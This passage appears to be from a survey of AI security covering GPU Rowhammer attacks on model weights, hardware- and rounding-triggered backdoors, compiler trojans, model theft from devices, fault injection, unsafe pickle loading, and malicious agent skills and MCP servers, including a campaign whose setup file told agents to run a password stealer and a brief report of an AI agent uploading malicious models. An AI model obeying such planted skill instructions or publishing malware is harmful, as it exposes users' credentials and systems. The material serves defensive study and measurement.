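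Lin and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers. The attacker and victim took turns on one GPU, and the memory manager quickly reused freed space, so the researchers could steer the victim's weights onto a memory cell they knew would flip. They tried four of the eight flips, with 50 placements for each model. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit and reduced every model's accuracy to almost nothing. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 0.02%, which is the source of the often-quoted loss of "up to 80%". The other two flips hit fraction bits and did almost no harm.

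These figures come from the most damaging of the 50 placements, but on average eight placements were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. The attack did not do comparable damage to 32-bit models, because none of the known flips fell on their highest exponent bit.

### From sabotage to control of the computer

Later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in these tables and gained access to all of the A6000's memory. They could then copy another program's secret keys and a language model's weights. They also cut classifiers' accuracy to zero by altering a single instruction in a shared library. This left the weights unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the attack, although a classifier that suddenly gets everything wrong will attract attention.

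They then took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The attack therefore threatens single-owner workstations as well as shared cloud machines, if the attacker can run an ordinary program on the machine's GPU.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two related attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) greatly increased the number of flips by opening the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows. The table compares results on the A6000 with error correction off.

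| Attack | Flips per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

GPUThor produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per GB across four workstation cards. On the A6000, finding a useful flip and taking over the GPU's page tables took about a minute, compared with nearly 22 hours using the GPUHammer method. The researchers found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the memory used in most data-centre AI chips. This doesn't show that those cards would resist other methods, since the A6000 looked far less vulnerable a year earlier.

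### Error-correcting memory and Nvidia's response

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory controller identify a flipped data bit. Tests suggest that the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This code corrects one flip in a block and detects two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, and the controller then "corrects" the wrong bit and reports no problem.

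ECC's extra bytes take up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues also measured a slowdown of 3–10% in machine-learning programs. These overheads are modest, but they give operators a reason to leave ECC off. The GPUBreach study found two cloud providers that left it off by default on these cards. Newer Hopper and Blackwell cards whose memory chips contain their own ECC turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

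GPUThor produces so many bit flips that several sometimes land in one block. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. A detected but uncorrectable error crashes every program on the card and forces a reset. These errors occurred roughly once an hour, which would let an attacker keep a cloud machine out of service for more than a fifth of the time.

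The silent error also let the researchers take full control of the host. Some of the detected errors did too on computers with the IOMMU off, because the card keeps running for about ten milliseconds before the driver stops it. ECC still made the attack much harder, since preparation took four days instead of about a minute. The researchers tested the attack against ECC on only one of four cards, the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the attack defeats ECC on all four.

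Nvidia issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing, warned its members that a driver update does not fully solve the problem. It told them to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on, starting with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter largely stops after a few thousand, and a silent miscorrection counts as a successful repair.

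### A backdoor split between model and chip

An attacker who can alter the chip can plant a backdoor without relying on chance bit flips. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. They adjusted the model so that up to three of its neurons produce unusually large values when a trigger, such as a small red square, appears in an image. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors a few bits of those neurons' values. When it detects the large values, another circuit raises the score of the wrong class.

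An ordinary software backdoor stores the whole path from trigger to wrong answer in the model's weights. The split backdoor stores only part of it there, so a scanner can run the model file with the trigger present and still get the right answer. The attack succeeded every time on three small image datasets and nearly every time on the larger ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

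The attacker must be able to change both the model and the chip, as a manufacturer could if it received a customer's model and built a custom chip for it. Amgain and colleagues limit their claims to such custom chips for small devices and exclude general-purpose GPUs. They call the added circuits undetectable because the increase in area and power can be as small as 0.01%, but they ran no hardware detection tests. Their experiments support the claim about model scanners much better than the one about chip inspection.

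No one appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. Amgain and colleagues consider the threat urgent and cite documented backdoors in other chips, including a military-grade one, but acknowledge that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widespread. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few buyers can inspect a finished chip and a trojan's effects may look like a random fault.

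### Backdoors that depend on rounding

A model can also behave differently on two chips that nobody has tampered with. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly affects the total. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

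Such differences rarely change the predicted label, because one class usually scores far higher than the rest. The attacker changes the model so that two classes almost tie on one chosen image, then makes further small changes until rounding produces different labels on two GPUs. A developer who tests the image on an office machine sees the right label, while the production server gives the wrong one.

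The researchers tested three image models on five Nvidia GPU set-ups, using 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of set-ups. The attack made the two GPUs produce different results in at least 94% of cases for nearly every pair. The exception was one model on an A100 and a partitioned A100, which produced identical bits and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

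This backdoor is much narrower than one that responds to any image with a red square. The attacker must choose the exact image in advance, and the method became ineffective with more than four images in one model. The backdoors are also fragile, as a single step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of them working. Changing the number of images processed together removed a backdoor only some of the time, so Möller and colleagues recommend the extra training.

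### A trojan added by the design tool

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip that customers can configure after manufacture. They assumed that the attacker controlled part of the compiler, and made it add a small circuit to the network's last layer without changing the model file.

The circuit counts inputs and starts to interfere at the fifth. In the most damaging version, it then assigns every image to the same class. On a real board, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the one in ten expected from always answering with the same digit.

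FINN's own check missed the trojan because it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reaches five. Testing six inputs in a row would have exposed this version, but an attacker can choose a longer delay. A 32-bit counter can delay the trigger for 4.3 billion inputs. Running that many would take 25 days at the speed of the larger network in the study, about 2,000 images a second, and eight more bits would extend this to 17 years. Testing alone therefore cannot rule out a delayed trigger, so someone also has to examine the generated circuit for logic that the model does not need.

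### How well can buyers detect a compromised chip?

Design verification examines a chip before manufacture, when changes are still cheap. Engineers simulate the design or prove that it obeys stated rules. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to plan such tests for one module of NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design. The module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the researchers saw it forward 30 of them to other parts of the chip. They do not call this an exploitable flaw, since the surrounding chip may block such senders first. The finding is a missing check rather than a trojan. Verification finds only violations of rules that someone thought to write, and it cannot detect changes made later at the factory.

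A laboratory can look for changes made at the factory by comparing a chip's structure or behaviour with that of a reference chip trusted to be clean. This comparison misses a trojan that was already in the licensed design, because the reference chip contains it too. Detailed imaging can also destroy the sample, so a clean result for one chip does not prove that the rest of the batch is clean.

Power measurements are less intrusive but may not be sensitive enough. The FINN trojan changed the board's power use by no more than 9 milliwatts, about half a percent. HAMLOCK's lowest figure, 0.01%, would be 0.2 milliwatts on a chip that draws 2 watts. If trojan-free chips of the same model varied by even 1%, or 20 milliwatts, a measurement of total power would not reveal changes this small. Sensors that measure a small part of the chip might do better, but neither study tested them.

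Tests on the final hardware cover the model, compiler and chip together. They should use the production chip and software settings, because a rounding backdoor may be inactive on the developer's machine. As with software backdoors, these tests miss any trigger that the testers don't include. A buyer can keep testing during normal operation by rerunning a sample of real inputs on a second platform and comparing the final answers. This would work well against HAMLOCK, whose model gives the right answer on a clean chip. But if the buyer rechecks 1% of inputs and the attacker uses the trigger once, the chance of catching it is 1%.

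The second platform should come from a different supplier, or both may contain the same trojan. Chips from different brands can still contain the same trojan if they share a licensed block, a compiler or a factory. Mixing suppliers also creates the rounding differences that Möller and colleagues exploited, so running a model on several kinds of chip without comparing their answers exposes the buyer to another attack.

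## Tests on models embedded in small devices

The hardware attacks above required either access to the supply chain or a program running on the victim's machine. But an attacker can buy an embedded device such as a smart doorbell, open it and study it for months without anyone noticing.

What the attacker learns from one unit usually applies to every unit sold, because manufacturers tend to install the same model throughout a product line. If the units also share an encryption key, extracting it from one unlocks them all. Separate keys prevent that, but an attacker who copies the model from one unit still has the model that runs in the others. Repairs are slow because many devices rarely connect to the manufacturer and some remain in use after its support ends. The devices also have little memory and battery power to spare for defences.

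### Copying models from phones and microcontrollers

The simplest way to copy a model from a phone app is to unpack the app and look for files with extensions such as ".tflite". Encryption blocks this, but the app has to decrypt the model to use it, and *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that copy it from memory at that point. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that an earlier survey by Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did protect them. Together, these figures would make about 80% of the apps vulnerable (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

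Phones now also run small language models, which are expensive to develop. *FlexServe* (2026) notes that these models process chat history and screen content, so an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can steal both the weights and the user's data. One defence is a protected execution area, a part of the processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. These areas are too small and slow for a whole language model, so some designs keep only the light calculations inside and pass the heavy ones to the phone's graphics processor, with the weights disguised.

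Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several of these disguises in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, and the disguises mostly shuffle its columns, multiply each column by a secret number or add structured noise. Shuffling and multiplying preserve the proportions within a column, so an attacker who downloads the public model the developer started from can match each disguised column to its closest original. Comparing several disguised versions of the same weights removes much of the noise.

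The researchers tested four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters, and gave the attacker at most 1% of the data for the task. On average, the stolen copies were 1.45 times as accurate as copies trained without access to the private weights, compared with 1.46 times for copies made from the undisguised weights. All the tasks were classification, so the results do not show how well a stolen copy would generate text. A new disguise that also mixes rows and columns together reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to that of copies trained without the weights, but the researchers did not adapt the attack to this disguise.

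A microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside many cheap devices, often keeps its model in memory on the chip. Even if the manufacturer has locked the port for reading that memory, an attacker can sometimes learn the contents by causing errors. Suppose a laser pulse forces one stored bit to 1. If the model's output changes, the bit was 0, and if it stays the same, the bit was probably already 1. Hector and colleagues used this approach in 2023 on a 32-bit microcontroller. *BarkBeetle* (2025) uses brief drops in the supply voltage to steal decision trees, a simpler kind of model. This takes much cheaper equipment than a laser attack.

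### Recovering a model from power use and timing

A chip's power use depends slightly on how many of its bits change at each step. In correlation power analysis, the attacker feeds the device known inputs and records its power use. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would change. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

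Early results made it look practical to recover a neural network from the physical signals of the device running it. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites researchers who reconstructed an unknown network from its electromagnetic signals, and others who recovered networks from several microcontrollers by measuring their power use. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues object that such experiments covered toy networks or, at most, the first two layers of larger ones. They simulated attacks on complete, trained image classifiers, at first with noise-free recordings.

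| Target | Layers | Secret values | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For the classifiers, the goal was a copy as accurate as the original, which is easier than recovering every weight exactly. The network's depth affected the attack's results far more than its size did. A trained network discards variation layer by layer, so the inputs reaching the deeper weights are too similar to tell the candidate values apart. Rounding also makes neighbouring candidates produce identical sums. The failed attack on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing.

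Noise made the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier physical attack on a small graphics processor, then simulated 12.24 million recordings of another trained classifier. They recovered 33.9% of the weights in its first layer and 1.7% in its second. Collecting that many recordings at ten a second would take two weeks.

These results are less reassuring for the smallest devices. The simulated models used 16-bit fractional numbers. Microcontrollers often use 8-bit whole numbers, which the researchers did not test and may be easier to recover. Attack methods are also improving. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a way to recover a 32-bit weight after profiling the device's signals, and *Double Strike* (2026) reports breaking countermeasures based on approximate calculation. Chips that process several weights at once are harder to attack because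 their signals overlap.

Timing mostly reveals a model's structure. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 studies, describes an attack on a mobile graphics processor that identified network structures from the duration of each operation. The attack was 97.2% accurate even when the operations' names were disguised. The attacker still has to find the weights, but knowing the structure helps. In a 2022 study, information from cache timing made model extraction up to 5.8 times more effective.

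### Forcing a wrong output

An attacker can also make a device miscalculate by briefly lowering its voltage, adding a pulse to its clock, or aiming an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. Researchers have tested laser attacks on microcontrollers since at least 2018. Lasers are precise but require laboratory equipment and an opened chip package, while clock glitches require less equipment and preparation. In 2025, Lee and colleagues used a clock glitch on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, to cut short a model's last calculation, which made the model assign every input to the same class.

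A random error often has no effect on a model's answer. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a backdoor triggered by a specific error. They first used a Cortex-M4 to find a pulse that reliably changed one byte, then built a model that chose the attacker's class whenever that byte took the faulty value. The table shows how often a single attempt produced the error needed to trigger the backdoor.

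| Where the error occurs | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage drop |
|---|---|---|
| Input image, handwritten digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| First layer, handwritten digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Second layer, handwritten digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| Second layer, photographs | 5.8% | 100% |

Once the error occurred, the backdoor worked every time. All four backdoor scanners detected the version with its trigger in the input image of a digit. Only one detected the second-layer version for digits, and none detected the second-layer version for photographs, because most of the scanners search for triggers in the input.

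The attack requires a lot of access. An attacker must tamper with the model before delivery, obtain an identical board for practice and later get close to the victim's device. The researchers also added a signal to the device's software to mark when to fire the pulse. Without it, an attacker would have to infer the timing, for example from the chip's power use.

Errors can last longer in a device that keeps learning. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, glitched a microcontroller running controllers that store a value for each action in each situation and choose the action with the highest value. After each action, the controller updates the value:

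new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value)

Here α sets the speed of learning and γ the weight given to future rewards. If an error makes an action's stored value infinite, the system always chooses that action, and ordinary updates leave the value infinite. In a traffic simulation, one infinite value made the total waiting time at a junction 148 times longer, although less than 4% of the table was corrupted. The researchers found no voltage glitch that would reliably force the traffic controller to choose a particular action.

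### What an attacker can do with a stolen model

A thief who copies a model from a device can sell the copy or build it into a rival product. The thief can also test altered images on the copy until one fools it, then use that image against every device that runs the model. A similar model can be enough for this attack. Huang and colleagues report identifying the public models that app developers had started from, building similar ones and fooling 38 of 53 real Android apps.

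A partial copy of a model is also useful to an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. With more recovered layers, they needed less training data, and their altered images fooled the original model more often.

The attacker still has to get the altered image in front of the device. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical on phones, whose owners normally choose what to photograph. A doorbell or traffic camera is easier to attack this way because it films whatever strangers put in front of it. Defence research has neglected this use of stolen models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack studies they reviewed concerned altered inputs, but none of the 44 defence studies did.

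### Protections from start-up to output

Secure boot begins with a small program that nobody can rewrite. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software can check the model in the same way. This establishes that the device started with approved files, but it uses some storage and adds a short delay. Secure boot does not hide the model or detect later changes, and a well-timed glitch may make the device skip the check. A 2024 survey, summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, judged secure boot practical on microcontrollers. It found encrypted network connections too demanding, along with masking, which hides power signals by mixing in random numbers. That verdict is too broad for larger microcontrollers, some of which run encrypted connections.

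Signed updates apply the same check to new software. Rollback protection adds a version counter that can only go up, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old release with a known flaw. To survive a power cut during an update, the device also needs enough storage to hold the old and new versions at once. The signature shows who approved the update, but it gives no protection if someone steals the signing key or the manufacturer unknowingly signs a backdoored model.

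Encrypting the weights protects a model if someone copies the storage chip, but decryption takes time and working memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that apps that encrypt only the model file still leave readable weights in memory.

A protected execution area keeps those readable weights away from a compromised operating system. It uses memory and reduces speed, so designers resort to the disguises that Zhou, Li and colleagues broke. Many small chips, including the Cortex-M4, have no such area. Even where one exists, it does not necessarily stop physical attacks. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used several glitches in a row to defeat the glitch protections on Arm chips with a protected area.

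In remote attestation, a server sends the device a fresh random number. The device uses a key held in hardware to sign this number and a hash of the software and model it loaded. The reply shows that a device with that key loaded those files, and the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. The exchange requires a connection and time to compute the signature. It does not show that the model is free of backdoors or that the device remains unaltered afterwards. An attacker who extracts the key can also forge replies.

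Output checks look for errors while the device is working. Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of input data by doing it twice, each time with a different random number added and then removed, and comparing the results. In 500 single-pulse attacks, the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time and none succeeded. Two precisely timed pulses could defeat it. Applying the same check to the model's main calculation replaces one instruction with ten, which would make the model roughly ten times slower.

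Slooff and colleagues stored three copies of a traffic controller's table and took a majority vote. This corrected the errors they injected, but glitches could still halt the device. The vote also cannot correct a false reward that reaches all three copies, or an error in the voting code.

### A memory budget

Suppose a camera uses a microcontroller with 1,024 KB of storage, 256 KB of working memory and a 64 MHz clock. It runs the eight-layer classifier from the power experiments, with each weight stored in one byte. The figures below for the model follow from its published structure, and the other figures are plausible assumptions.

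| Item | Storage | Working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 537 KB | 64 KB |
| Camera and network software | 200 KB | 100 KB |
| Secure boot | 32 KB | Freed after start-up |
| Encrypted connection | 60 KB | 40 KB |
| Left over | 195 KB | 52 KB |

Classifying one image takes about 39 million multiplications. At two clock cycles each, that is 1.2 seconds. If decryption takes 50 cycles per byte, the further protections would cost:

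| Protection | Extra cost | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Space for a complete second version during updates | 797 KB of storage | No |
| Decrypting the largest layer in one go | 256 KB of working memory | No |
| Decrypting 16 KB at a time | 16 KB of working memory and 0.4 seconds per image | Yes |
| Two spare copies of the model, for voting | 1,074 KB of storage | No |
| Running the model twice and comparing answers | 1.2 seconds per image | If the camera can wait |
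| Tenfold slower checked calculation | About 11 seconds per image | Hardly ever |

None of the storage requirements would matter on a server with many gigabytes of memory. The camera's designer could add a separate storage chip to make room for updates, but an attacker can remove that chip and read it, so its contents would need encryption and signatures. The designer could instead replace the model in place and keep a small recovery program that can download it again after a failed update, but the camera could not classify anything until that download finished.

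## Measurements of model, tool and skill registries

The designer of that camera would probably start with a pretrained model from a public hub, and someone building an agent would also look for tools and skills in public registries. Researchers have scanned these sites to count unsafe and malicious components, though most of the counts measure exposure rather than harm. Some researchers have also traced how far the components spread.

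### How loading a model can run code

A saved model consists mostly of numbers, but the program that loads it also has to rebuild the objects that hold them. Python's pickle format stores instructions for doing this. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions one at a time. Some import a function, some call it, and others alter an existing object. The instructions normally rebuild the layers of a network, but an attacker can write a file that imports a function for running system commands and then calls it. The command runs while the file is loading, with the permissions of whoever opened it.

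Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout, so they contain no instructions to run. But some models also need custom Python code, which the publisher stores beside the weights, so changing the weight format does not affect it. Transformers, Hugging Face's main software library, can run this code through a setting called trust_remote_code.

| Route | When it acts | Does a numbers-only format remove it? |
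|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | During loading | Yes |
| Attached scripts that a configuration calls | Usually during loading | No, because the scripts are separate files |
| Unsafe operations saved as part of the network | When the model runs | Only if the developer rebuilds the network from trusted code |
| A backdoor in the weights | When the trigger appears | No, because the backdoor consists of numbers |

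Pickle-based model files are still common. Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found 9,544 such files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and one file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

### Where flagged models end up

A scan of a hub shows how many risky files exist, but not whether anyone uses them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. It searches public GitHub code for their names and traces them into software packages, fine-tuned derivatives and Spaces, which are small applications that run on Hugging Face.

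A flag means that an automated scanner found something unsafe or suspicious, such as a pickle file that imports a risky function. It does not prove that the file is harmful or that its publisher meant harm. Attackers do publish malicious models, including some that an AI agent uploaded in November 2026, but the share of flags due to such models is unknown.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent of use |
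|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model for classifying text sentiment had over 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors.

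Some of this use is harmless. The flagged model with the most references in code is a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated testing. The flagged model with the most derivatives, 100 of the 419, is YOLO11, an object detector from Ultralytics. Qin, Li and colleagues classed a file from the YOLO11 repository as benign, although all three established scanners they tried had flagged it. A model's name in a program also does not show that anyone ran the program. However, the search covered only public code and missed names that programs assemble as they run, so these models may be used more widely.

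Nguyen, Le and Babar analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, to find out how developers load flagged models. They converted each program into a graph of its data and control flow, then searched the graphs for recurring structures. In some, the program gave the model's name directly to a loading function. In others, the name first passed through a variable or another function, or its use depended on a condition.

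None of the recurring structures checked where the model came from, compared a hash or removed unsafe content. The conditions only dealt with practical matters, such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on disk. This method finds common patterns, so it could miss a few projects that do check.

The researchers also found 553 loading steps that could trigger the specific flaw the scanner had reported and lacked the relevant protection. For pickle files, 272 steps used functions with no safeguard, and 261 omitted or disabled an available one. Omitting it is less dangerous in newer versions of PyTorch, which have restricted pickle loading by default since 2025. Separately, 48 steps enabled trust_remote_code.

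### Flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, either on the user's computer or over a network. Most measurement studies of these servers have looked for exploitable weaknesses, which are usually programming mistakes.

Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Their analysis tool found exploitable flaws in 833 servers and suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions in 18. They also found ways for an attacker to take over a legitimate server's listing. Some listings exposed the owner's access token in a setup example, and others linked to a GitHub address that someone else could claim after the owner moved or deleted the project.

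Scanner errors can distort such counts. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of those in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of them, most often that the server accepted network connections without authentication. When Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 56% were real. The share of real findings ranged from 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands. Correcting each type of finding for its error rate reduced the 11.1% to about 7.6%.

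In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of reading their code. Of 640 servers confirmed on the public internet in July, he audited 414 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. About 92% of the audited servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to control access. Between two measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so a list of vulnerable servers can soon be out of date.

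### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to more than 30%. They cover different registries and months, but the largest differences probably come from how researchers decided that a skill was malicious.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a high standard of proof. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries and searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched for warning signs, such as an attempt to send the passwords out. Two reviewers examined the 762 candidates that showed at least one warning sign and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker was responsible for 54% of these.

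Their count is a minimum. The researchers reviewed 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that did not activate within the test's 60-second limit.

*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) instead counted skills that already carried a warning label on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. The security company Koi audited the same registry twice in early 2026, as described in *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*. *MalSkills* (2026) ran an automated detector on seven registries, and two reviewers checked every skill it flagged. *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) gives the security company ESET's own classification of 900,000 skills from popular repositories.

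| Study | Skills examined | Basis for the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Test runs and two reviewers | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| ESET | 900,000 | The company's classification | Over 3,000 malicious (0.3%) and 25,000 suspicious (2.8%) |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | The company's audit | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Koi, second audit | Over 10,700 | The company's audit | 824 malicious (about 8%) |
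| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | ClawHub skills | The platform's warning labels | Over 30% suspicious or malicious |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | A detector and two reviewers | 400 of 620 flagged skills malicious |

Many legitimate skills need to run commands or read files, which can be enough to trigger a warning, so the 30% figure is not a malware rate. The percentage of skills that Koi found malicious fell between its audits even though their number more than doubled, because the registry grew faster. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during its reporting period.

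Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in the text file that tells the agent how to use the skill and 8.5% in bundled programs, so searching only the programs would miss most of them.

### Components that change after approval

A skill can be harmless when a user or registry checks it and become malicious later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an August 2026 report, reconstructs a campaign in which this happened.

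On 2 July, an attacker copied the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the registry skills.sh by 5 July and were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred to this document only for installing or starting Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only those files would have seen no hostile command.

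The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs, which was the total for several related skills and not a count of people. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so if users usually installed them together, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000. Zenity does not know how many people lost passwords.

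The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, Python's public package index. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for three weeks.

MCP tools can change in the same way. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing them, points out that once a user has approved a tool, the standard software does not usually recheck the tool's full definition before each use. The provider can then change what the tool does without triggering a new approval request.

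Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 41%, the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. In 370 servers (4.2%), the network address moved to a different host while the registry name stayed the same, which is another change an attacker could use. Most of these changes may be ordinary maintenance. The registry does not record tool definitions, so the study could not detect changes in what the tools did.

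A second study found much less change. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) summarises *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), in which Bharti, who runs a commercial MCP scanner, followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Only 8.6% of the servers' descriptions changed, and the 5% of servers with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total. Bharti's percentage covers only descriptions, includes servers that never published a second version, and spans a shorter period than Kraishan's version histories.

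Version numbers do not reveal every change. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From 22 days onward, seven tools responded differently than at the start, although every server's recorded version was the same. A different response can have a harmless cause, such as a change in the tool's data, but it gives the user a reason to check the tool again. In a simulated attack in which a tool became malicious, such checks reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

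### Package names that models invent

Coding agents also install ordinary software packages, and a model sometimes names one that does not exist, because it has learned what package names tend to look like and can produce a plausible one. The installation normally fails, but if an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions. A programmer might look up an unfamiliar package first, but an agent with permission to install software may install it without checking.

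The attacker has to predict which package name a model will invent, so the danger depends on whether models repeat invented names. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also took prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43% of those names appeared every time. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

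Attackers may already be reserving package names. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found hundreds of registered but empty packages and believes attackers were keeping them for later use. One cannot tell from an empty package whether its owner expects the name to be invented, typed by mistake or referenced in a future skill.

Checking that a package exists does not help, because the attacker's package exists. It is safer to let the agent install only packages and versions from an approved list, and to have a person review additions. Running the installation in a sandbox without access to passwords limits the damage if the reviewer makes a mistake.

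### How reliable are the scanners?

A scanner examines a component before anyone uses it. Most pickle scanners compare the functions that a file imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes false alarms, because legitimate models sometimes need functions that attackers also use. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the study of popular repositories "unsafe". Qin, Li and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them benign.

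Their own scanner, DITTO, follows how the file would use each function. It imitates the loading process without carrying out the risky operations, keeps the steps connected with them, and asks a language model whether those steps look like normal loading. The researchers compared it with three established scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms among benign files | Misses among malicious files |
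|---|---|---|---|
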